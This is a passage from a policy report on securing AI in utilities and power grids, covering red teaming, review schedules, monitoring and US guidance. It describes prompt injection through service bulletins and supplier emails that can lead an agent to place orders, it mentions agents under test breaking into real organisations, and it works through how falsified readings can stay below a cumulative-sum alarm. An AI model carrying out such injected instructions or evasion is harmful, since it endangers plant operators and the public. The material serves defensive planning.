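| Production at one station | Lets planners use forecasts where a standby pump exists | Staff who ignore the forecasts or trust them too much | Differences at other stations |

The agencies also recommend regular AI red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Testers of the pump model might alter its training records or live readings. For an assistant, they might hide an instruction in a service bulletin and see whether it changes the answer. The operator should also test the limits around the AI by assuming the attack on it has succeeded and checking whether the controller still rejects the resulting command.

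Utilities can get some help with testing. CESER (2026), the US Energy Department's cybersecurity office, announced the Mjölnir testbed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in April 2026 to evaluate models used in energy operations, planning and grid management. FedScoop reports that it allows like-for-like comparisons of how robust models are. In July, CESER added Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and agents in power systems and OT. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* describes another project, STAISYS, in which researchers place AI in emulated energy systems and simulate attacks on it. Comparing models can help a utility choose one, but it doesn't show what that model would do with the utility's own documents, sensors and permissions.

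Tests of agents need containment too, since agents under test broke into real organisations in 2026. That October, CISA and the NSA issued voluntary guidance on securing the environments in which developers test AI models. According to Johnson, it is the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject. A utility can contain its own tests by giving its test bench no internet connection and no accounts that work in the live plant.

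Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports on a July 2026 survey by Takepoint Research. Nozomi and another security vendor sponsored the survey, and both gain from alarming results. Just over a third of respondents had controls meant to protect their AI from manipulation, but only 7.6 per cent were very confident in those controls on the basis of testing. Only 11.9 per cent had formally mapped which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety or continuity of service. An operator that has not mapped those decisions cannot know where to put human approval or a fallback.

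### False alarms and acceptance thresholds

Before testing, the utility has to decide which results are good enough. The agencies ask operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults, because a detector that looks accurate can still produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose that one reading in 10,000 comes from a faulty pump. A detector catches 95 per cent of faulty readings and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of normal ones. The share of alarms that are real is

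(0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0094,

or 0.94 per cent. More than 99 of every 100 alarms are false, because normal readings are so much more common than faulty ones. The table shows the effect of various improvements over a million readings, of which 100 are faulty.

| Detector | Faulty readings caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
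| Catches every faulty reading | 100 | 9,999 | 0.99% |
| One-tenth of the false alarms | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| Two such detectors that must agree | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Better detection hardly helps, while cutting false alarms helps a great deal. The last row assumes the two detectors make mistakes independently. But two models reading the same worn sensor would often be wrong together, for much the same reason the automatic check in Xia's simulation failed.

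If the utility takes hourly readings from 50 pumps, the first detector produces about 12 false alarms a day and one real alarm roughly every nine days. Staff would soon have good reason to ignore it. An acceptance threshold should therefore include a maximum number of false alarms per shift, based on how many the staff can investigate.

The utility also needs enough test cases. If a detector catches all 59 faults in a test, the utility can be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 95 per cent of faults like those. At the rate above, the 50 pumps would take about 16 months to produce 59 faulty readings, so the utility has to stage most of its faults on the test bench. It can measure false alarms sooner in the live plant, where about 30,000 normal readings without a false alarm, or 25 days' worth, would support a false-alarm rate below 0.01 per cent. Both calculations assume that the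 readings are independent. Successive readings from one pump are not, so the utility should test for longer.

### Missing standards and unproven explanations

Operators cannot yet look these thresholds up in a standard. The agencies say that international technical standards for AI are broadly aimed at IT, and they list the lack of OT-oriented standards as a challenge. They point to three documents on AI security from ETSI, a European standards body, and tell operators to judge whether such standards apply to their plants. They also warn that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that infrastructure requires.

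Explanation tools leave a similar gap. The agencies encourage operators to request clear explanations of how an AI system reached its output, so that staff can check it, but they call it an open question whether current explanation techniques are adequate for OT. For the pump model, an explanation might list the vibration readings that most influenced the forecast. That could help an engineer notice that the model relies on a faulty sensor, but it would not show whether the forecast is right. Until better tools exist, a technician can get stronger evidence about the pump from a handheld vibration meter than from the model's explanation.

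## When an operator must review again: schedules, trigger events and monitoring

A security review describes a system as it was when the reviewers finished. Afterwards engineers fit new impellers, vendors replace models and attackers acquire better tools, so some of the ratings become wrong. An operator can set a date for the next review, list events that require an earlier one, or monitor the system for signs of change. Regulators mostly set dates, because they can easily check whether an operator has met them.

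### What binding rules require

The table covers rules that bind operators directly or through a regulator.

| Rules | Fixed interval | Changes that call for earlier action | Mention of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American electricity standard CIP-010-4 | Vulnerability assessment every 15 months; for the most critical systems, also a check for changes every 35 days and a live test every 36 months | New equipment in the most critical systems | None |
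| EU NIS2 directive (2022) | None for power or water; yearly risk review for cloud companies, data centres and some other digital providers, under a 2024 regulation | Significant changes or incidents, for the same digital providers | Only as a tool for defenders, in the preamble |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | None; regular review throughout the system's life | A "substantial modification" of the AI system | Its whole subject, but these rules start on 2 December 2027 |
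| Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 and 2023 risk-programme rules | Yearly report to the government; "regular" review of the programme | General duty to keep the programme up to date | None in the 2023 rules |
| UK Cyber Assessment Framework, version 4.0 (2025) | None | Technical changes, changes of use and new information about threats | Yes, since version 4.0 |
| Singapore's Cybersecurity Act 2018 and 2022 code of practice | Risk assessment every year; audit every two years | The regulator can order another assessment after a material change | No requirements for AI in the 2022 code |

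The most detailed deadlines are in the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the North American power grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. NERC's *CIP-010-4*, the version now in force, is meant to prevent and detect unauthorised changes to the grid's computer systems. *Initial Performance of Recurring CIP Standard Requirements*, from MRO, one of the regional bodies that oversee compliance, lists the deadlines in CIP-010-4 and related standards. One of the related standards, for example, requires power companies to test their recovery plans in a realistic exercise every 36 months.

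A 15-month limit gives a company that assesses its systems every year three months' leeway. These assessments are narrower than a security review. The company looks for weaknesses, sometimes only on paper, and plans repairs. The standard does not require it to rate likelihood or impact again, so it can meet every deadline while relying on an old estimate of what attackers can do. Companies that have only low-impact systems are exempt from the standard.

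EU countries apply NIS2 through their own laws, which may add deadlines. Under EU law alone, a waterworks may have no fixed review date while the cloud company that hosts its AI has one. The UK framework sets no fixed dates. It describes good practice, including risk assessments that operators update as circumstances change, and regulators use it to judge the operators they supervise. In the United States, water systems serving more than 3,300 people follow a five-year review cycle.

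The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating AI in plants. It classes AI as high-risk when used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The makers of such systems will have to manage risk continuously, and operators will have to monitor how the systems perform. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and National Law Review reports that it moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. But according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the transparency obligations generally still apply from August 2026. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start will come under them only if its design later changes significantly.

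As of December 2026, no rule in the table sets a review date specifically for AI systems. An operator in Singapore must cover its AI in the yearly assessment if the AI is part of a designated critical system, and an American power company may cover its AI incidentally if it runs on equipment that the CIP standards protect. CISA's voluntary guidance addresses AI in plants directly and recommends "regular" audits, risk assessments and review sessions with vendors, but it doesn't say how often.

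### Events that reopen a review

A utility that reviews its AI every January will not review it again until the following January, even if a vendor replaces the model in February. It can avoid that delay by deciding in advance which events require a new review. The table lists some of these events for the water utility.

| Event | Example | What the utility should reassess |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's model update | A new model answers the technicians' questions | Accuracy on known questions and resistance to hidden instructions |
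| New permission or connection | The agent that orders spare parts can now edit the maintenance schedule | The worst an attacker could do through the agent |
| New data source | The document store begins loading incident tickets from contractors | Who can put text in front of the model |
| Incident or near miss | A worn bearing fails without a warning | The likelihood of missed warnings, at every station that uses the model |
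| Official warning | An advisory names a controller that the utility owns | Whether the controller is exposed, then the likelihood of an attack |
| New attacker capability | A freely downloadable model completes an attack that only the leading models managed before | The capability ratings of less skilled attackers |

The utility need not repeat the whole review each time. An advisory about one make of controller does not affect the rating for floods, and a utility that owns no such controllers can record that and close the matter the same day. Warnings have become frequent. Between August and early December 2026, US agencies issued the Siemens advisory, an alert on agentic attack tools and an FBI warning about AI-enabled campaigns. An operator that started a full review after each one would soon treat reviews as a formality.

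Small changes can also combine to create a risk. Suppose the spare-parts agent at first reads only the stock list and drafts orders for a person to approve. In March it starts reading suppliers' emails, which seems harmless because it can only draft orders. In June the utility lets it place small orders itself, which seems harmless to a reviewer who remembers it reading only the stock list. Anyone who can email the utility may then be able to make the agent place an order. Reviewers would notice this if they compared the agent with its state at the last full review rather than its state before the latest change.

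The list also works only if someone connects the event with the AI. The mechanics who fit new impellers have no reason to think of a security review, and the people who maintain the review may never hear about the impellers. Adding a question to the work order about whether any software uses the machine's readings would take little effort. The question can't help when the change happens at the vendor and nobody tells the utility.

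### Whether change-control rules catch a silent model update

Many assistants run on a vendor's servers, so the vendor can replace the model overnight without changing the product's name, its screens or the customer's account. The new model may be better on average but still give a worse answer about a particular pump.

A model's abilities can change significantly between versions with the same name. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI received a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview after publishing results for an earlier one. The newer version completed the simulated attack "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates. Its tests measured attack skills rather than maintenance advice, but an operator has no reason to assume that a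 model's advice stays the same when its other abilities change.

Under CIP-010-4 a power company keeps a baseline, a record of the operating system and program versions, open network ports and patches on each protected system. It must authorise any departure from the baseline, and it must check its most critical systems for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days. These controls would catch a new version of an AI program on the company's own computers, but they might miss a new file of model weights if staff count that file as data instead of software. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, an update changes nothing on the company's computers, so the baseline still matches.

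FERC approved revised standards in March 2026 that take effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). NERC wrote them mainly to let companies use virtual machines, which are software copies of computers. One of them, *CIP-010-5*, no longer requires a baseline configuration. It requires authorisation only for changes that alter a cyber security control, such as a password rule or a malware scanner, and each company defines which changes do so. An update that changes a model's advice about switching but leaves the controls alone would not need authorisation under this standard.

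When the rules do cover an update, the company must confirm that the software came from the real supplier and arrived intact, and that the altered security controls still work. For the most critical systems, it must first test the change in a way that limits possible harm. None of these steps requires querying the model, so a genuine update from an honest vendor could pass them all even if it made the model worse at recognising an overloaded line.

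| Rule or advice | Model on the operator's own equipment | Model on the vendor's servers |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-010-4, in force now | Catches the update if the baseline lists the model as software | Misses it |
| CIP-010-5, from April 2028 | Catches it only if the update alters a security control | Misses it unless a security control on the company's side also changes |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Catches unplanned changes that affect compliance or the system's purpose | The same, although the operator depends on the maker to recognise the change |
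| Singapore's Cybersecurity Act | Owner must report the change if it may affect cyber security | The same, but the owner may not know of it |
| CISA's 2025 guidance (voluntary) | Vendor should disclose signs that the AI can give improper advice | The same, but CISA does not ask for notice of each update |

The AI Act's test is the only one in the table that concerns what the AI does. Under this test, planned changes that the maker describes in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This suits a model that the maker retrains every month within set limits, but an operator would have to read the assessment to learn those limits.

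According to Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), cloud-based services may widen power companies' duties to manage supply-chain risk under the revised rules. A company could use these duties as a reason to add terms on model updates to its contracts. The vendor would state the exact version in use, give 30 days' notice of a replacement, and keep the old version available while the company tests the new one. A small utility may not get these terms, so it also needs its own way to detect changes.

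### Catching gradual change with a cumulative-sum chart

CISA advises operators to log an AI system's inputs and outputs, record a known good state, and set thresholds for safe behaviour. In its example, software uses statistical process control to check a maintenance model's forecasts for outliers. Factories have used this family of methods since the 1920s to tell a real change in a process from ordinary variation.

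The simplest method is a fixed limit. Staff calculate the average of a reading in normal operation and its standard deviation, a measure of how far readings usually stray from the average. An alarm sounds when one reading is more than three standard deviations above the average. This three-sigma limit catches large jumps quickly but is slow to detect a modest, lasting shift, because it tests each reading separately instead of combining evidence from several.

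The cumulative-sum chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds that evidence up. Let x(t) be the reading at time t, measured in standard deviations above the normal average. Starting from S = 0, the software calculates

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k),

and raises an alarm when S exceeds h. The allowance k is the amount of deviation the chart forgives at each step. A reading below the allowance lowers S, and S cannot fall below zero, so a long quiet period does not build up credit that would hide a later problem. Common choices are k = 0.5 and h = 5.

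Suppose that a pump's vibration readings start to run about one standard deviation too high.

| Reading number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x(t) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| S(t) | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

The chart raises an alarm at the tenth reading, although no single reading came near three standard deviations. After a shift of one standard deviation, each reading has a 2.3 per cent chance of crossing a fixed limit of three standard deviations, so that limit takes about 44 readings (1/0.023) on average to raise an alarm. The next table gives the average number of readings before an alarm for other shifts, assuming the readings are independent and follow a bell curve.

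| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Cumulative-sum chart | Three-sigma limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 940 | 740 |
| 0.25 | 140 | 340 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 160 |
| 1 | 10 | 44 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2 |

The chart detects small shifts much sooner than the fixed limit and raises fewer false alarms. The fixed limit is slightly quicker only for large jumps, so many engineers run both. The figures overstate how well both methods work in a real plant, where readings taken close together tend to be similar, as with a pump's vibration at eleven and at noon. This similarity produces false alarms in clusters, so staff may have to take readings further apart or raise h.

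Staff also have to choose what to chart. The best measure of drift in the pump model is the gap between its forecasts and what happened, but the utility has to wait 30 days to check a 30-day forecast. Although it can chart the vibration readings or the forecasts straight away, those charts show only that something has changed, so a technician with a handheld instrument still has to look for the cause.

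A similar chart can help with an assistant, which produces sentences rather than measurements. Each week, the utility could ask it the same 100 questions and score its replies against answers agreed on by the utility's engineers. If the assistant usually gets about 95 right, its weekly score has a standard deviation of roughly 2.2. If an unannounced update lowered the score to 88, a chart designed to detect falling scores would raise an alarm in two or three weeks. If the score fell only to 93, the alarm would take about three months. When the vendor announces an update, the utility can instead run the questions several times that day.

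### Manipulation that stays below the alarm

An attacker who knows k can avoid the alarm. If every false reading is at most 0.5 standard deviations above average, then x(t) − k is never positive and S stays at zero for ever. Adding up the formula over *n* readings shows how much room the attacker has. The readings can total as much as

h + k*n*

standard deviations before the alarm sounds. With the usual settings that is 55 over 100 readings, an average of 0.55 each.

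The harm depends on whether small errors accumulate. Suppose a tank's software calculates the water level from the flow in and out, and the inflow meter has a standard deviation of 2 litres a second. An attacker who overstates the inflow by half of that, 1 litre a second, adds 86,400 non-existent litres a day to the calculation. The calculated level stays normal while the tank empties. In a process that reacts only to the current reading, the same error might never matter.

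The attacker has to replace the readings completely, though, rather than add to them. If the attacker adds a constant 0.5 to the real readings, their ordinary variation carries S over the threshold after about 38 readings on average. Replacement readings smooth enough to avoid this have unusually little noise, which a second check on variation could detect.

A slower attack works if the software keeps updating its baseline. Suppose it compares each hourly reading with the average of the previous 24, and the attacker raises the readings by 0.005 standard deviations an hour. The average follows closely, so each reading looks only about 0.06 standard deviations too high, and the alarm sounds about once every 560 readings instead of the usual 940. Staff would have trouble telling the extra alarms from ordinary false ones. After 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, the readings have moved by five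 standard deviations.

With a fixed average, the same attack would trigger the alarm in a mean of about four days. But a fixed average also triggers an alarm whenever the season changes or a mechanic fits a new part, and staff tired of those alarms will want to update it automatically. A utility can keep the average fixed and let staff reset it only after an independent instrument confirms the new level. It can also keep the original average and compare the latest readings with it at each yearly review.

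### Whether a yearly review keeps up with AI

Monitoring shows changes in the operator's own system, but it does not show that attackers have acquired a better model. On that question the evidence is a measure called the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a year that means growth of

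2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10,

or tenfold. METR measured this on largely software tasks. Its public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that it could check.

AISI tests models on cyber tasks such as finding and exploiting a flaw, and requires them to succeed 80 per cent of the time. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, down from 8 months in November 2025. The table shows how much attackers' tools would improve between reviews if each rate continued.

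| Time between reviews | Growth at METR's rate (software) | Growth at AISI's February rate (cyber) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.6 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 6 times |
| 15 months (CIP-010-4) | 18 times | 9 times |
| 24 months (Singapore's audits) | 100 times | 34 times |

The last rows are the least certain, since nobody knows whether either trend will hold for two years. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and mostly estimated how long its tasks would take an expert. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat its trend by a wide margin, and AISI could not tell whether growth had sped up or jumped once. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong from early 2026, estimated the same tenfold growth rate and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no slowdown so far.

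The more serious doubt is whether benchmark hours correspond to real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that they do not, because benchmark makers prefer tidy tasks that a program can mark right or wrong. In Naam's data on tasks inside AI companies, models with an 80 per cent success rate managed tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam also finds that, between June and October, the real figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations.

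The OpenAI data still show rapid growth at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents completed 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026 and 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete at those rates had more than doubled in seven months, equivalent to more than tripling in a year.

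These lower success rates are the more relevant ones for an attacker. A company that wants an agent to do its research needs it to be right nearly every time, while an intruder who fails can try again at the next utility. Breaking into a computer is also like a benchmark task in that the intruder can see at once whether it worked. But real networks have defenders, and damaging a plant takes knowledge of its process that neither METR nor AISI tested, so tenfold growth in task length does not mean a tenfold increase in risk.

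A reviewer can use the figures more modestly, to set the date of the next look. Suppose that the review judged an attack unlikely because it would take an expert about L hours of work, and that models can now do H hours. If the horizon doubles every D months, it reaches L after

D × log₂(L/H) months.

For a 100-hour attack and METR's 27 hours for H, the reviewer's reason for the rating needs checking after about 7 months at METR's rate and 9 at AISI's. At one doubling every seven months, the slowest pace consistent with OpenAI's figures, the figure is 13 months. A yearly review would come too late in two of the three cases. The attack may still not be possible when the check is due. If Naam is right about real tasks, H is much smaller and the attack is further off.

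### Cost and maintenance windows

Operators have good reasons to resist frequent reviews. Suppose a full review takes four people two weeks, or 320 hours. Quarterly reviews would take 1,280 hours a year, about eight months of one person's work. At a utility with a single IT employee, they would leave less time for patching and backups, which prevent more attacks than an updated review document does.

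Conditions at the plant also limit what an operator can do after a review. Thapa and colleagues list limited testing windows and ageing equipment among operators' constraints. A power station may stop for major maintenance only once every 18 months or longer. If reviewers find in March that a controller needs new software, engineers may have to wait until the next outage to install it, and the installation also carries risk. Reviewers who return every quarter could then report the same unfixed problem four times in a year.

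US regulators accept part of this argument. CIP rules have long let companies seek exceptions where compliance would force them to retire equipment early or replace it at great cost. NERC's proposal for the new standards would have let companies use these exceptions without reporting them. FERC agreed that companies still needed exceptions, but found that unreported ones would remove meaningful oversight. FERC (2026) sought consistent use of the exceptions and alternative safeguards where companies rely on them. It ordered NERC to write criteria, collect reports and publish anonymised figures every year (Troutman Energy Report).

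The argument applies less strongly to reconsidering a rating than to testing or replacing equipment. A utility can ask whether hacktivists are still a low-capability threat without stopping a pump. If the rating changes, it can often respond without an outage by removing a controller from the internet, changing a password or taking a permission away from an agent. It could keep the full review yearly and spend two days each quarter (64 hours a year) on the entries that depend on what attackers' AI can do.

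Even 64 hours may be too much for the smallest utilities, but much of that work is the same everywhere. For example, a freely downloadable model's ability to attack a common make of controller is the same in every town. An industry association or agency could publish that part of the assessment every quarter, and each utility would only need to check whether it has the controller and who can reach it.

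## How government agencies revise their assessments, guidance and rules

A utility that relies on an agency's assessment of attackers' AI needs the agency to keep it up to date. US agencies have revised their assessments, guidance and rules on AI in infrastructure on fixed dates, after attacks, and when AI models gained new abilities. Nearly all of these documents are voluntary for the companies that own the infrastructure.

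### The yearly sector assessments

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required the lead agencies to report on AI risks in their sectors every year, starting in 2024. The agencies submitted their first assessments on time that January but did not rate the level of risk in any of them. In December 2024 GAO urged Homeland Security to correct its guidance quickly so that agencies could use it for the next round, due in January 2025.

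The order gave agencies 90 days to complete the first round of assessments, which made them due by 28 January 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. If the second round was due exactly a year after the first, the requirement lapsed eight days before that deadline. GAO has documented the January 2024 assessments but has not recorded whether any agency submitted a second one. President Trump's June 2026 order on AI security did not restore the yearly requirement.

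The lead agencies also have duties under National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), which kept the list of 16 sectors in 2024. Homeland Security told GAO that the government had paused the memorandum because a March 2025 executive order on state and local preparedness started a review of federal infrastructure policy. Officials expected final guidance from the review in June 2026, after which agencies would need more time to plan. In February 2026, officials estimated that they would carry out the audit's recommendation by 31 March 2027, 27 months after GAO made it.

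The policy review explains only part of this delay, since CISA had already revised the assessment template once without waiting for a new policy. But a better template would achieve little while no order requires agencies to complete it every year. Congress put the five-year review cycle for water systems into a 2018 law, so a new president cannot end it by revoking an order.

### Guidance that follows events

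Agencies can publish advice without an order from the president. Between December 2025 and November 2026, US agencies issued or joined at least nine documents that relate to AI in infrastructure or to attackers who use it.

| Date | Subject | Issued by |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AI in operational technology | CISA, Australia's cyber agency and seven partner agencies |
| April 2026 | Zero trust for operational technology | CISA, the FBI, and the Defense, Energy and State departments |
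| May 2026 | AI agents | Cyber agencies of five countries |
| 10 June 2026 | Patching priorities (BOD 26-04) | CISA |
| August 2026 | Attacks on Siemens controllers | NSA, CISA and three other US agencies |
| October 2026 | Exhausted AI quotas and budgets | Cyber agencies of five countries |
| October 2026 | Zero trust for defence and national security OT | NSA |
| 16 October 2026 | Testing of frontier AI models | CISA, NSA and the Commerce Department |
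| 30 November 2026 | Agentic attack tools | CISA |

In the zero trust security model, a network continually verifies users, devices and communications because an intruder may already be inside. According to ExecutiveGov, the NSA warned in its October zero trust sheet that attackers use AI to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits faster. Only BOD 26-04 is binding, and only on federal civilian agencies.

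The August advisory, the testing guidance and the November alert followed particular incidents, while most of the others responded to trends. The warnings also broadened as attacks spread, from one manufacturer's controllers in August to campaigns against infrastructure sectors worldwide by early December.

Agencies that wait for incidents can describe what attackers actually do, but only after an attack has happened and been noticed. Volt Typhoon, for example, had been inside some networks for years before the 2024 advisory. Responding to a public incident also takes time. The agencies published their testing guidance 87 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026.

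### Patching by risk

CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04 (BOD 26-04) changes how quickly federal civilian agencies must fix software flaws. It replaced two earlier directives with a single set of deadlines based on four questions, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*:

- Can outsiders reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited?
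- Can an attacker fully automate the exploit?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

If all four answers point to the highest risk, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether an intruder has already used it, because a patch does not usually remove an intruder who is already inside. In some cases agencies can leave low-risk flaws until the system's next major upgrade.

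The first three questions concern likelihood and the last concerns impact. The directive therefore includes the estimate of likelihood that nearly all the sector assessments lacked, without requiring anyone to give a percentage. If the directive applied to a water utility, the utility would have three days to fix a flaw in its remote-access gateway that criminals were exploiting automatically to take full control. An unexploited flaw in an internal reporting program might wait until the next upgrade.

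CISA wanted agencies to spend less time on minor flaws so that they could fix the dangerous ones sooner. At one large agency it studied, only 1 per cent of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. CISA officials also cited a Verizon report showing that organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws in the catalogue in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before, and that the median time for a full fix had risen to 43 days.

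The directive treats flaws deep inside a network as less urgent. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026), CISA's reason is that intruders there mostly use stolen passwords and badly configured systems, which patches do not fix. Volt Typhoon works this way, so an organisation could meet every deadline and still have the group in its network.

*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, calls the directive's timelines "bordering on unrealistic". It adds that organisations may struggle to verify whether attackers can automate an exploit, and that the guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch or that attackers exploit before CISA lists them. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) also reports doubts about how well CISA can carry out the plan after budget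 and staff cuts.

The full timelines take effect on 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires its suppliers to adopt matching rules by the same date, so operators that use those suppliers may benefit. AFCEA reported that CISA only "strongly encouraged" infrastructure operators to follow the directive. Operators would find the three-day deadline hardest to meet on plant equipment, where engineers need to test patches first. A utility could take an exposed controller off the internet while it tests the patch, which would change the answer to the first question.

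CISA will also update the directive's instructions whenever circumstances change, reassess the deadlines each fiscal year, and report to senior officials annually. Agencies must monitor the catalogue for new entries, so a newly exploited flaw can become urgent without any change to the directive.

### The June 2026 order and its capability threshold

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Its abilities sped up White House work on a new AI policy, and officials there disagreed about how much control to seek. An early draft would have made government vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. President Trump called off a signing ceremony in late May, saying he disliked parts of the order and feared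 it would hurt the United States in competition with China, as Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reported. The version he signed on 2 June cut the proposed government access period from 90 days to 30.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), makes a model's abilities the reason for reviewing it. Agencies had to build a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can hack, and set a threshold. The director of the NSA decides whether a model crosses that threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model".

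The process for developers is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. Partners get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the partners' access, though some news reports described them as ending with public release. The order does not specify how long partners have the model before public release. It also forbids agencies from using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence.

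The length of the partners' early access matters more to an operator than the government's 30 days. In the Verizon figures, the median time to fix a known exploited flaw is 43 days, so about half would still be open six weeks after work on them began. With only two weeks of early access, many partners could find flaws in their systems, but few could finish fixing them before the model's wider release.

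The order also told CISA to help state and local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argued that access to a model would not by itself make an organisation with a tight budget and a small security team safer. Such an organisation would also need tools that fit its work and people to install them. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear how the government would pay for these services, because the order relies on existing budgets.

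### What agencies have delivered since the deadlines

| Task in the June order | Due | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Directives for federal civilian agencies | 2 July | CISA issued BOD 26-04 on 10 June |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | 2 July | The White House announced Gold Eagle on 14 July; CISA and the Treasury launched its reporting tool in August |
| Classified benchmark and threshold | 1 August | The White House has classified both |
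| Voluntary framework for early access | 1 August | The White House said it met the deadline, but had not published the framework by mid-October |
| Choice of trusted partners | No date | The order gives no criteria, and the government had published none by 9 October |

Gold Eagle, the White House's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, is meant to stop companies and agencies from searching for the same flaws twice. Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026) reports that a team of government and industry engineers checks the reported flaws, ranks them and works on fixes. At the launch, the White House declined to name the companies involved. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the White House also had not said which agency would run daily operations or how it would protect sensitive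 data.

Gold Eagle, the tool launched in August, has a narrower job than the clearinghouse the White House had described. It screens reports of flaws found with AI and removes duplicates before CISA's existing system handles them, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. It cannot require companies to fix anything. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026) in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government had promised too much but expected the programme to help organisations decide what to patch first. For a utility with one IT employee, that would be more useful than a longer list of flaws.

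The early-access framework is harder to judge because outsiders cannot read it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. The benchmark and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups from the left and the right want the White House to publish it and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and it was unclear which models it covered, who had access to it and whether developers could share their models with foreign governments.

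There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers could learn which abilities the government considers most dangerous. Those reasons do not explain why the unclassified framework remains unpublished. A utility cannot use a secret threshold to trigger its own review unless agencies announce that a model has crossed it. Otherwise, the utility has to rely on published tests.

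The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not rely on AI companies for funding, should assess the evaluation standards, while the government keeps the final decision. It also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. An extra assessor would use some of the available time, which may already be short. Theo Bearman, another of the researchers in Rosen and O'Brien's collection, noted that outside testers working with AI companies had struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time allowed.

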